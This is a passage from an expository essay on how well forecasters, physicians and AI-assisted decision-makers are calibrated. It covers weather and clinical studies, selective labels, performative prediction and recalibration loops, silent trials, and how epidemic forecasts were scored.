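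The Great Falls experiment also gives a calibration record for rain and snow. The table shows the final probabilities the forecasters gave for five Montana towns after seeing the guidance.

| Stated chance | Forecasts | Rain or snow fell |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 952 | 2% |
| 20% | 526 | 10% |
| 30% | 271 | 23% |
| 40% | 149 | 25% |
| 50% | 172 | 49% |
| 60% | 110 | 41% |
| 70% or 80% | 37 | 46% |

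The forecasters' probabilities were too high almost throughout the table. They averaged 20%, while rain or snow fell in about 12% of cases. Up to 50%, higher forecasts did correspond to more frequent rain or snow, but above that a higher figure gave users no more information. The table covers one dry winter at one office, and many of the forecasts concern the same storms. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) drew on both regular and experimental forecasts and concluded that forecasters could state such probabilities reliably. Weather forecasters' reputation for perfect calibration is thus a fair description of what the profession can do, though some offices fell short of it.

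Forecasters' skill with probabilities can be narrow, as an experiment in St. Louis showed. Fourteen forecasters gave the chance of rain at each of five gauges and the chance of rain anywhere in the metropolitan area. Rain at any gauge is also rain in the area, so the chance for the area can't be lower than the chance at any gauge, and should usually be higher. But on 59 of 770 occasions the forecasters gave the area a lower chance than their highest figure for a single gauge, and on another 685 they gave it a chance equal to that figure.

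The forecasters' figures for the five gauges, by contrast, agreed closely with the average they gave for the whole area. The official forecast was the average chance of rain at the individual points in an area, and the weather service checked it at one official gauge. So forecasters had years of outcomes for rain at a point but none for rain somewhere in the city. Murphy and Winkler blame misconceptions about the area forecast. They do not test this explanation, but it fits their results.

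Today's hurricane forecasters are also well calibrated on some forecasts but not others. Several times a day, NHC forecasters estimate, in steps of 10%, the chance that each patch of disturbed weather will become a tropical cyclone. In 2025 they made 664 such forecasts for the Atlantic and 721 for the eastern Pacific. Their two-day probabilities were generally well calibrated in both oceans. Their seven-day probabilities have been too low across most of the range since 2023, when NHC extended the outlook from five days to seven. This bias has persisted even though outcomes arrive within a week and NHC publishes the bias every year, so feedback isn't enough for good calibration unless someone acts on it.

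### The pneumonia clinic

In *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*, first published in 1981, Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (2009) asked physicians at an outpatient clinic to estimate the probability of pneumonia in about 1,500 patients with a cough. The physicians greatly overestimated the risk. Only about 20% of the patients they gave an almost 90% chance of pneumonia had it. The Great Falls forecasters' errors were small by comparison.

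The physicians gave more weight to symptoms that predicted pneumonia better, took account of absent symptoms, and seemed to allow correctly for how common the disease was. They could rank patients sensibly by risk, but the probabilities they gave were far too high.

A companion paper, *Feedback and the Illusion of Validity in a Medical Clinic* (Bushyhead and Christensen-Szalanski, 1981), found that the physicians relied on chest X-rays to diagnose pneumonia but did not order them for every patient who had it. They therefore learned what pneumonia looked like from the cases they had already suspected. The signs they came to rely on predicted pneumonia less accurately than the signs common to all the cases, including those they had not X-rayed.

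An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose 1,000 patients have a cough and 30 of them have pneumonia. Crackling sounds in the chest occur in 100 patients, 15 of whom have pneumonia. Fever also occurs in 100 patients, 24 of whom have pneumonia, so it is the better sign. A physician who believes crackles are the better sign X-rays only the patients who have them. She finds 15 cases, all with crackles but only 12 with fever, which appears to confirm her belief. She sends the other 15 patients with pneumonia, 12 of whom have a fever, home with a diagnosis of bronchitis and never learns that they had pneumonia.

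Selective X-rays explain the physicians' choice of signs better than their inflated probabilities. The physician in the example X-rays every patient she suspects, and 85 of the 100 X-rays come back clear. If she had written down "80%" each time and tallied the results, she would have seen that her estimates were far too high. The cases hidden from her are the ones she missed, and seeing them would have pushed her estimates up. Two other causes seem more likely. Nobody scored the physicians' estimates the way forecasters' were scored, and a physician who fears missing a dangerous disease may state a high probability to justify the X-ray.

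Christensen-Szalanski's *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment* gives some support to the second explanation. Most physicians behaved as if they had a cutoff probability above which they treated the patient as having pneumonia, but the cutoff varied widely among them. Because the probabilities had no agreed meaning, each physician could use an inflated scale and still act sensibly on it.

AuntMinnie's *Health practitioners overestimate likelihood of disease, study says* describes a more recent survey with similar results, in which practitioners estimated the chance of disease in written cases. Senior physicians put the chance of pneumonia at 95% after a positive X-ray, compared with 46 to 65% in the scientific literature, and at 50% after a negative one, compared with 10 to 19%. They put the chance of breast cancer after a positive mammogram at 50%, when the correct figure was 3 to 9%. Less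 experienced practitioners made larger errors. Written cases leave out much of what a doctor sees in a patient, so they may exaggerate the errors, but a 50% chance of pneumonia after a negative X-ray would be hard to justify in practice too.

### Where physicians are well calibrated

Physicians can estimate some probabilities well. In *Evaluating and Combining Physicians' Probabilities of Survival in an Intensive Care Unit* (Winkler and Poses, 1993), four types of physician estimated each patient's chance of survival on admission. All four groups were reasonably well calibrated. The most experienced group did best overall, mainly because it was better at distinguishing patients who would live from those who would die. Averaging several physicians' estimates for the same patient improved accuracy further, though combining the estimates of the two best types worked better than averaging all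 four.

Intensive-care physicians usually learn within days or weeks whether a patient lived, and they learn this for nearly every patient, including those they had not worried about. Death is also unambiguous, whereas a cloudy X-ray may or may not show pneumonia. Intensive care is not exactly like weather forecasting, because a low estimate of survival may influence how long doctors continue treatment, but it is a much closer match than the pneumonia clinic.

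Physicians' estimates of heart disease fall in between. *Assessing Physicians' Estimates of the Probability of Coronary Artery Disease* (1992) compared physicians' estimates for 250 patients with published rates for similar patients. The physicians could rank broad groups correctly, but their estimates were too high where disease was rare and too low where it was common. People who lack a clear record of outcomes often pull their estimates towards the middle in this way.

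*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes the conditions that separate these cases. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had studied errors of judgement, while Gary Klein, also a psychologist, had studied experts such as fire commanders who make good decisions quickly. They agreed that intuition deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough for some cues to predict the outcome, and the expert has had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They add that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold, because people can be equally sure of judgements formed without them.

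Next-day rain meets both conditions. Pneumonia in a clinic is regular enough, since some signs predict it, but doctors get no such feedback on patients who aren't X-rayed. Kahneman and Klein also observe that professionals are often expert at some of their tasks but not at others that look similar, and may not notice where their expertise ends. The St. Louis forecasters were in that position when they forecast rain somewhere in the city.

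By the same test, it is unclear how well hurricane forecasters can judge a learned model. NHC's forecasters still have little practice with Google's model. They get prompt feedback, but on only about a dozen storms a year, and the developer may change the model just as they are learning how it behaves.

### Clinicians working with AI

If people could tell when to overrule an AI system, a person working with one should do better than either alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that had tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, especially in tasks that called for a decision. Adding AI tended to help when people alone were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person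 tended to make the result worse.

Great Falls fits this pattern, since the forecasters gave most of the weight to their own figure although the guidance scored slightly better. The experiments cover many kinds of task and some old AI systems, and most participants were not experts with years of feedback on their decisions. A well-trained clinician might therefore still improve on a good system, but the experiments show that this should be measured rather than assumed, by comparing the clinician using the AI with the AI alone as well as with the unaided clinician.

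Working with an automated system every day may also erode a person's skills. In 1977 the American meteorologist Leonard Snellman warned of "meteorological cancer", in which forecasters pass on automated guidance and gradually lose the ability to do without it. The best-known recent evidence on such skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the video. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

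Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. Allowing for chance, the fall was between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

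The most obvious explanation is that the doctors had come to rely on the marks and searched less carefully without them. Other changes over those months, such as in the mix of patients or the workload, could also have contributed, because the study did not assign doctors at random to use AI. In the later period the detection rate with AI was about 25%, lower than the doctors had managed without it a few months earlier. This suggests that the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, although the fall in detection without AI remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for some differences between patients. Three months is also too short to show whether the effect lasts, and 19 doctors in one country are a small sample. The study does not establish that AI use erodes skill, but it is a good reason to run a randomized trial and to keep measuring how doctors perform without AI.

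But Kahneman and Klein's conditions make the effect plausible. A doctor who misses an adenoma doesn't find out at the time. If the system marks most adenomas, the doctor also gets less practice at finding them, and the remaining feedback is mostly about the system's marks. Weather forecasters are better protected because the next day's weather shows them their mistakes whether or not they relied on a model.

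### Oversight without feedback

Many organisations plan to have an AI system make recommendations and a person approve or overrule them. Suppose the system gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong and the reviewer overrules it 60 times. If 40 of those decisions correct an error and 20 replace a right answer with a wrong one, errors fall to 30. If only 20 correct an error and 40 introduce one, errors rise to 70. The reviewer overrules the system 6% of the time in both scenarios, and may feel equally confident.

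The organisation can tell these reviewers apart only by finding out what was true in the cases they overruled. To learn which errors they let through, it also has to check some of the cases they approved. In a hospital, those are the patients nobody suspects of having the disease, so ordinary practice won't reveal whether they have it. The pneumonia clinic could have X-rayed a random sample of the coughing patients its physicians meant to send home. Alternatively, the organisation could give reviewers a few cases whose answers it already knows.

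When errors are rare, a random sample must be large to find even a few. If 1 in 100 of the patients sent home had pneumonia, the clinic would have to X-ray about 300 of them to find three misses, exposing the other 297 to a little radiation for no benefit to themselves. Without such a check, a reviewer can still stop an obviously absurd recommendation, such as an adult dose for a newborn. But an organisation that relies on the reviewer for subtler errors has no evidence that he or she catches more of them than he or she introduces.

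## What goes wrong when outcomes are slow, missing or changed by the prediction?

Everyday weather forecasts are unusually easy to check. Rain gauges record rain whether or not anyone forecast it, whereas the physicians at the pneumonia clinic never learned about the cases they sent home. Outcomes arrive within days and in large numbers, and forecasters agree on how to measure them. The forecast doesn't change the weather, the laws of physics stay the same, and nobody is trying to make the forecast fail.

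*Who's afraid of synthetic data?* (Vanin, Hagar and Glazier, 2026) draws on weather forecasting in a proposal for simulating individual patients, but also explains the limits of the comparison. The rules governing living tissue can change as it adapts to a treatment. Medicine has no long, uniform record of disease comparable to the ERA5 reconstruction of past weather. And when a patient takes one drug, no number of extra records can show how that patient would have responded to another.

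The table compares ordinary weather forecasts with learned systems in the other three fields.

| Condition | Everyday weather | Medicine | Aviation | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes arrive within days | Yes | In intensive care, but not for most cancers | Yes | For errors a user can check, but not for gradual harm |
| There are many outcomes | Yes | For common diseases | For routine flights, but not for accidents | For everyday use, but not for the gravest harms |
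| Outcomes come to light whether or not anyone acted | Yes | Often not, if nobody ordered a test | Mostly, from flight recorders | Often not, since developers rarely see what users do with an answer |
| People agree on the measurement | Yes | On death, less often on diagnosis | Mostly | Often not |
| The prediction doesn't affect the outcome | Yes | No, if doctors act on it | No, if pilots act on it | No, if users act on it |
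| The underlying laws are stable | Yes | Partly, since bodies and treatments change | Mostly | No, since users, tools and models all change |
| Nobody tries to defeat the system | Yes | Usually | Usually | No |

These entries are generalisations, and a single task may meet more of the conditions than its column shows. Survival in intensive care, for example, meets more of them than pneumonia in a clinic does. It therefore makes more sense to check the conditions for a particular use than for a whole field.

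When outcomes are slow, evaluators have to wait, and when they are few, the margins of error are wide. Missing or altered outcomes are more dangerous because they bias the score. Collecting more of the same data then makes the wrong score look more certain.

### Storm reports and pilots' reports

Even weather services lack some of these conditions when they depend on people's reports, as they do for tornadoes. The US National Weather Service began scoring its severe thunderstorm warnings in 1979. A warning counted as correct only if someone reported severe weather in the warned county while the warning was in force. Reports of severe thunderstorms were 86% higher in the four years after 1979 than in the four years ending in 1979, an increase of more than 10,000 (Hales 1987, *An Examination of the National Weather Service Severe Local Storm Warning Program*).

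The weather probably hadn't changed enough to explain the rise in reports, which was 330% in the area covered by the office in Columbia, Missouri, and 62% in the rest of the state. In 1980 the Columbia office had started calling police and civil defence agencies after storms to ask for reports. It also had a new radar, a new manager and better-trained volunteer spotters, so the calls can't account for the whole increase. Hales thought that Columbia was now giving its counties a better service. But an office that searches harder for hail will score better even if its warnings haven't improved, so scores from before and after the change aren't comparable.

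In Lincoln County, Colorado, forecasters issued 205 warnings in the four years to 1979, and people reported four severe events. Hales suspected that many of the warnings were right and that too few people lived there to confirm them. Some forecasters told him they considered how likely a report was before deciding whether to warn. People in remote places could get fewer warnings because their storms were harder to verify.

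Turbulence forecasts have a similar problem. Meteorologists have long checked them against pilots' reports, but pilots report only occasionally, and mostly when they meet turbulence. Williams, Pocernich and colleagues (2010), in *Verification of aviation turbulence detection, nowcast, and forecast products*, call these reports "essentially useless" for verifying probability forecasts. A pilot who trusts a correct forecast may also avoid the rough air, leaving no report to confirm the forecast.

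### Outcomes that only some decisions reveal

In other fields, whether an outcome is observed often depends on the decision that a system is supposed to improve. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of bail, where courts learn whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases that defendant. Machine-learning researchers call recorded outcomes "labels", and these labels are selective because the judge's decision determines which of them exist.

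Judges see things in court that never reach the file, such as a relative who promises to bring the defendant back, so the defendants they jail are probably riskier than their files suggest. Evaluators who score an algorithm on released defendants, and assume that jailed ones would have behaved like released ones with similar files, are therefore likely to overrate an algorithm that would release the jailed ones.

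Lakkaraju and colleagues get round this by comparing judges who differ in leniency. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 70, of whom 12 fail to return. Suppose also that the algorithm jails the 20 defendants it ranks riskiest among the lenient judge's 90. The outcomes of the remaining 70 are all on record. If fewer than 12 of them failed to return, the algorithm did better than the strict judge at the same release rate. The comparison works only if both judges receive similar cases, and it can't show how the algorithm would handle the 10 defendants whom even the lenient judge jailed.

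*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same problem at a company that made very small loans, which D'Amour advised as a graduate student. When loan officers approved an applicant whom the AI system would have refused, the repayment record showed which was right, but when they refused someone whom the system would have approved, there was no loan and so no record. To test whether the system was too lenient, the company could therefore use only the records of people to whom it had already lent.

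*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael et al., 2024) proposes a randomised design in which people still make every decision. Suppose a bank assigns 2,000 applicants at random, half to officers who see the AI system's advice and half to officers who don't. The officers without advice approve 600 people, of whom 540 repay. Those with advice approve 650, of whom 595 repay. Nobody knows how many people in either group would have repaid if everyone had received a loan, but random assignment makes the number about the same in both. So the officers with advice turned away about 55 fewer people who would have repaid, and they made 5 fewer bad loans. The bank learns how much the advice helped without lending to anyone its officers refused.

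The design assumes that the outcome depends only on the decision, not on how the officer reached it. This seems safe for loans but is less safe in medicine, where a patient might be less likely to take a drug after hearing that a computer recommended it.

The trial can't show as precisely how the AI system would do on its own. Suppose it would approve 100 people whom the officers refused. If all of them defaulted, the system would make 100 more mistakes than the officers, and if all of them repaid, it would make 100 fewer. The true difference lies somewhere in that range. D'Amour explains that combining both halves of the trial narrows the range, but only lending to some of those people would eliminate it.

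### Predictions that change what they predict

Selective labels hide outcomes, but a prediction can also change the outcome it is meant to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative. In its example, a bank that expects an applicant to default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Predictions about people can be performative, meaning that they affect the outcomes they predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this research, goes too far in claiming that they always are, because a risk score that nobody sees changes nothing. But most organisations want a score in order to act on it.

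A model is performatively stable if it is still the best model for the data that appear once people have acted on it. To state this exactly, let *θ* stand for a model's parameters and *D*(*θ*) for the distribution of cases, with their outcomes, that results when people use that model. Let ℓ(*Z*; *θ*) be the model's error on a case *Z*. The model *θ*ₛ is stable if

*θ*ₛ = the *θ* that minimises E[ℓ(*Z*; *θ*)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(*θ*ₛ).

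Retraining a stable model on the data it helped to create gives the same model. In weather forecasting, the data distribution *D* doesn't depend on the model, so a stable model is just the best model in the ordinary sense.

Suppose a group of borrowers would have a 70% chance of default if the bank predicted 50%, and their risk rises by a fifth of a point for each point the bank predicts above 50%. (These invented numbers follow Perdomo and colleagues' biased-coin formula.) The bank predicts 70%, and 74% default. It retrains the model to predict 74%, and 74.8% default. With further retraining, the prediction settles at 75%, where it matches the default rate.

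Yet the stable model, which predicts 75%, doesn't have the best Brier score. It scores 0.188. If the bank instead predicted 83%, about 77% of the borrowers would default and the score would improve slightly, to 0.183. Weather forecasters can improve their expected score only by stating a probability closer to the true one. A bank can also improve its score by making defaults more certain, so the Brier score no longer rewards it for stating the true risk.

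*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) explains that an organisation can score well either by learning to predict people or by steering them. Only an organisation with enough power over people can steer them, but the score doesn't show whether it has done so.

Each round of retraining brings the model closer to a single stable point if people respond weakly enough to the model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) states the condition as *ε* < *γ*/*β*, where *ε* limits how far the data can shift for a given change in the model's parameters, *γ* measures how sharply the error rises as the parameters move away from the best ones, and *β* measures how abruptly the error's slope can change. In the bank's case, the distance to that point shrinks from 5 points to 1 and then to 0.2. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives an example that has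 no stable point, and some medical rules come close to such a case.

### A harmful model that looks accurate

Researchers often judge a medical prediction model by how well it ranks patients. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher predicted risk to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who doesn't, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

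*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to spare some dying cancer patients the side effects of radiotherapy. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and gives radiotherapy only to patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who would benefit.

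Suppose each group has 100 patients. When the hospital treated them all, 60 of the slow group and 40 of the fast group lived six months. Radiotherapy made no difference to the slow group but doubled survival in the fast group. Under the new policy, 60 of the slow group and 20 of the fast group survive, so 20 more people die within six months. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart, which looks like evidence that the model works well.

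A calibration check would reveal a problem, since the model predicted 40 survivors in the fast group and only 20 survived. But the hospital might then adjust the prediction to 20%. Predicted and actual survival would match, doctors would keep withholding treatment, and further retraining would change nothing. The adjusted model would still be harmful, even though it would be performatively stable and perfectly calibrated.

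A fall in the AUC can also mean that a model is helping patients. If doctors start giving an effective drug to patients with a high predicted risk, those patients' outcomes become more like everyone else's, and the model ranks patients less well. A hospital that withdrew the model for this reason would lose the benefit. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out whether a rise or a fall in the AUC indicates harm, depending on whether the hospital used to treat everyone or no one and whether the predicted outcome is good or bad. But they assume a model with a single yes-or-no feature and an unchanged mix of patients, and they recommend the method only for judging a model that a hospital adopted without proper evaluation.

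They also prove that if a model is well calibrated on past patients and stays so after doctors begin to use it, then either nobody's treatment changed or it changed only where it made no difference. A weather service wants its model to stay calibrated once it is in use, but for a model meant to change treatment, staying calibrated would show that it had been useless.

### Recalibrating a model that works

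Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk of a heart attack. Doctors treat anyone whose risk is at least 30%, and the treatment halves the risk. Only 20 of the patients have heart attacks, so the model appears to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two.

An analyst who compares the prediction with the outcome will recalibrate the model to 20%. The next 100 patients like these then fall below the treatment cutoff and go untreated, and 40 of them have heart attacks. The model now appears to underestimate the risk, so the analyst raises its estimate back to 40%.

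| Version | Stated risk | Treatment | Heart attacks | How the model looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | Yes | 20 | Twice too high |
| Recalibrated | 20% | No | 40 | Half what it should be |
| Recalibrated again | 40% | Yes | 20 | Twice too high |

No predicted risk is stable, because predicting 30% or more leads to an actual risk of 20%, and predicting less than 30% leads to an actual risk of 40%. Every second version results in 20 avoidable heart attacks.

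Recalibration is often right, so the analyst's decision is reasonable. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, describe EuroSCORE, a risk model for heart surgery that quickly went out of date as patients' outcomes improved, and whose successor took about 13 years to arrive. They want hospitals to monitor models continuously and feed the results back into them. But 20 heart attacks instead of 40 could mean that care in general has improved or that the model has prompted effective treatment, and the analyst can't tell which from the count. Jenkins and colleagues acknowledge that models can affect their own data. In this example, updating the model automatically and more often would only switch the treatment on and off more often.

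Doctors use different cutoffs. If the share of patients they treat rises gradually with the stated risk, retraining could settle at a predicted risk of 30%, with half the patients treated. The model would then be accurate, but 10 more patients in every 100 would have heart attacks than if everyone were treated. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves more generally that accurate predictions are always possible, however strongly they affect the outcome, but that they are often undesirable. Twentieth-century social scientists such as Robert Merton and Herbert Simon had debated whether such predictions were possible.

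### What it costs to break the loop

The hospital could withhold the model's score from the doctors of a random 5% of high-risk patients. If those patients got no treatment as a result, the hospital would see their 40% risk directly. It would need about 50 such patients, and so about 1,000 high-risk patients in all, for a four-in-five chance of telling 40% from 20%. About 10 of the 50 would have heart attacks that the treatment would have prevented. The hospital can justify this while it doesn't know whether the score helps, but the argument weakens as evidence of a benefit builds up.

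Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a trial that randomly assigns doctors to work with or without the model and compares the outcomes of all their patients. Randomising doctors instead of patients stops a doctor from applying what she has learned from the score to patients whose score she can't see. The trial measures whether patients do better, without needing to know anyone's true risk. But such trials are large. If a model reduced serious events from 10% of patients to 9%, a trial that randomised individual patients would need about 13,500 in each group. Patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes, so randomising doctors requires more patients. With 50 patients per doctor and a correlation of 0.05 between their outcomes, the trial would need roughly 46,000 in each group. The developer might replace the model before the trial ended.

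Comparing outcomes before and after the hospital adopts the model is cheaper, but anything else that changed at the same time will affect the result.

The developers could instead predict each patient's risk both with and without treatment. In the example, the model would then give a risk of 40% without treatment and 20% with it. If 20 of 100 treated patients had heart attacks, that would match the second figure, and nobody would have a reason to recalibrate. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024) note in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* that developers can also treat an ordinary risk model as a prediction of what would happen if nobody used it.

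The two figures, for outcomes with and without treatment, are hard to learn. Doctors tend to treat the patients who look sickest, so in past records the treated patients may do worse even if the treatment works. The developers need either large randomised trials that recorded enough detail about each patient, or records that include everything that influenced the doctors' choices. They can rarely be sure that records are this complete. Kim and Perdomo (2022) report in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* that every method then available for finding the best model when predictions affect outcomes relied on strong assumptions about that effect. Once everyone at high risk receives the treatment, new data can't show whether their untreated figure is still right.

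### Why a parallel run isn't enough

A silent trial, medicine's parallel run, tests a new model on patients who receive existing care, so in the notation above it measures the model's error on *D*(old). After the switch, the patients come from *D*(new). *D*(old) and *D*(new) are the same for a weather service, so the months before the switch are good evidence about the months after it, but in a hospital they differ by exactly the effect that the model was meant to have. In a silent trial of the heart model, 40 of 100 patients would have heart attacks and the model would look perfect, but a month after the switch it would look wrong.

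A silent trial doesn't solve the problem of selective labels either. If the silent model predicts a high risk for someone whom doctors send home untested, nobody may ever find out whether the prediction was right.

Silent trials remain useful for finding broken data feeds, absurd outputs and poor predictions under existing care, and they expose no patient to the model's mistakes. But once doctors start using the model, the hospital needs some way to know what would have happened without it. For example, it could withhold the scores of a few randomly chosen patients from their doctors for as long as the model is in use. A weather service can keep evaluating its old model alongside the new one, since it can compare both with the same weather.

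## How much of this works in medicine?

Medical outcomes are often hidden or slow to appear, and treatment changes them, but some parts of medicine are closer to weather forecasting than others. Epidemic forecasters already score their predictions every week in much the same way as meteorologists. Hospitals use a version of the parallel run, though less consistently, and randomised trials for questions that a parallel run can't answer.

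### A weather centre for disease

During the COVID-19 pandemic, *How can we weather a virus storm?* (Buizza, Capobianco and colleagues, 2021) proposed a Health Prediction Center modelled on ECMWF. The centre would collect health data from around the world, estimate the current state of the world's health, and issue probabilistic forecasts for the weeks and months ahead. It would also verify other organisations' health forecasts. Roberto Buizza had previously helped write ECMWF's account of how it upgrades its models.

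The proposal rests on a comparison with weather forecasting in the 1960s and early 1970s, when weather services collected few observations, often by different methods, and exchanged even fewer. The WMO then promoted common standards and set up a global network for exchanging data. During the pandemic, countries counted infections in different ways, so it was hard to tell whether a measure that worked in one country would work in another. Common standards for counting look like the easiest part of the weather system to copy, because they don't depend on disease behaving like the atmosphere.

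Buizza and colleagues concede that health models can't rest on laws like those of physics, as weather models do, because people can change the course of a disease by protecting themselves as it spreads.

Vanin and colleagues point out that ethics and practicality limit how many sensors doctors can attach to a patient and which experiments they can try. This is another obstacle to "digital twins", simulations of individual patients that doctors would keep updating with new measurements. Vanin and colleagues therefore expect the earliest benefits to come from predictions about groups of patients. A forecast of next week's hospital admissions in Ohio is one such prediction, and it can be checked within days.

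### Epidemic forecasts

In April 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Universities, companies and individuals sent in forecasts of reported deaths, and later of cases and hospital admissions. The hub archived each forecast before anyone knew the outcome, combined the forecasts into a weekly ensemble, and scored them all against the counts reported later. The CDC used the ensemble in its public communications.

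Teams gave their forecasts as ranges, such as a 90% chance of between 800 and 1,200 cases. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain how to score forecasts in this form. If a range runs from *l* to *u*, and the forecaster leaves a probability *α* outside it, the score (lower is better) is

(*u* − *l*) + (2/*α*) × the distance by which the outcome falls outside the range.

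For a 90% range, *α* is 0.1, so each case by which the actual count falls outside the range adds a 20-point penalty. Suppose one team predicts 800 to 1,200 cases and another predicts 950 to 1,050. If 1,000 cases occur, the first team scores 400 and the second scores 100. If 1,300 occur, the first scores 2,400 and the second scores 5,100.

With a penalty of 20, forecasters expect the best score when they report the range they believe. Raising the top of the range by one case adds 1 to the score, but removes 20 if the outcome lies above the range. A forecaster who thinks there is a 5% chance of that expects the two to cancel, so she has no reason to move the limit. The hub's measure, the weighted interval score, combines the scores for several such ranges with the error of the forecaster's middle estimate. It is a proper score, closely related to the continuous ranked probability score that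 meteorologists use.

The hub's baseline used the latest week's count as its middle estimate for each of the next four weeks. Evaluators divided each team's score by the baseline's, after adjusting for weeks the team had skipped, so a result below 1 meant the team had beaten the baseline.

The system forecast deaths well. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) covers 28 models over 79 weeks, in 54 states and territories and for the country as a whole. Accuracy varied greatly between individual models and over time. The ensemble was more consistent and did better than every model that contributed to it.

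Forecasts of cases were much worse. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) states in its abstract that most forecasts beat the baseline, but in its results only seven of 22 models did so for the states, and 11 for the whole country. The ranges were also far too narrow. Ranges that should have contained the outcome 95% of the time did so less than half the time while cases were rising in the winter of 2020, the Delta wave and the Omicron wave. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it posted, the reported count fell outside the ensemble's 95% range in most places at every forecast length.

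Deaths are probably easier to forecast because they follow cases by some weeks. Most of the models of deaths used reported cases as an input, so part of the outcome was already visible when the forecasts were made. Forecasting cases four weeks ahead requires predicting infections that haven't happened yet.

Lopez and colleagues scored about 9.7 million case forecasts, far more than any hurricane centre could collect. But about 97% of them were for individual counties, and neighbouring counties' cases tend to rise and fall together. The forecasts covered only about four large waves, so they provide much less evidence about the next wave than the same number of independent forecasts would.

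### Revised counts and changing behaviour

Health departments often receive reports late and revise their counts, which distorts both the forecast and its score. Suppose a state has 1,000 admissions in each of two weeks, but only 800 of the first week's have been reported when forecasts are due. The baseline predicts 800 for the second week and misses by 20%, although admissions did not change. A team that knows how late reports usually are will predict 1,000. Its advantage comes from knowing the reporting system, which is useful but different from knowing how the disease will spread.

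If evaluators scored the forecasts against the first published count of the second week, which might also be 800, the baseline would look perfect. The choice of ground truth therefore matters, as it did when ECMWF scored AIFS v2. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* scored its forecasts against two organisations' counts and got broadly the same results. That is reassuring about the choice between those datasets, but it doesn't measure how many infections both missed because nobody tested the patient.

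Changes in behaviour are harder to handle. The hub asked teams for forecasts that allowed for every possible change in policy and behaviour, including, in principle, the public's response to the forecasts. But teams explicitly assumed that social distancing or similar behaviour would change during the forecast period in only seven of the 28 models of deaths and three of the 26 models of cases.

Cramer and colleagues note that forecasts can feed back into the decisions that shape an epidemic. If people stay at home because of a forecast of 2,000 admissions and only 1,400 people are admitted, the forecaster gets a bad score for a useful warning. This feedback probably doesn't explain the failure in December 2021, because cases rose far above the forecasts, and a warning that people heeded would have pushed cases below them. The arrival of Omicron, a new variant, is a better explanation. Feedback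 might explain some of the error in January 2021, when cases fell much faster than the forecasts, but the scores alone can't separate its effect from the effects of holidays, new rules or immunity.

### Influenza forecasts

The CDC runs a similar hub for influenza, called FluSight, which now forecasts hospital admissions. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting*, which presents a competing model, ranks FluSight's ensemble 8th of 32 entries in the 2023–24 season and 20th of 42 in 2024–25. The ensemble's 90% ranges contained the outcome 86% of the time in the first season and 76% in the second. The competing model did better in both seasons, but its developers ran it retrospectively, so its scores are weaker evidence than scores from live forecasts.

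According to *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes*, admissions in the 2024–25 season had two peaks and reached more than 50,000 a week, compared with fewer than 30,000 and fewer than 25,000 at the peaks of the two previous seasons. Combining models helps little when most of them are wrong in the same direction.

Organisers can also give more weight to the models that have recently scored well. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts for influenza* tested several ways of doing this. In the 2023–24 season, the best one scored 9% better than the unweighted ensemble on national forecasts and 6% better on state forecasts. Since the evaluators chose the best of several versions after the season ended, part of the gain may be luck.

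Much of the weather method therefore works in epidemic forecasting, including public archives, common baselines, proper scores and ensembles, but there is less time to learn. A weather model has new cases every day, whereas FluSight had completed only three full seasons of hospital admission forecasts by the summer of 2025. The third season was so different that the first two were a poor guide to it.

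### Running a medical AI system in silence

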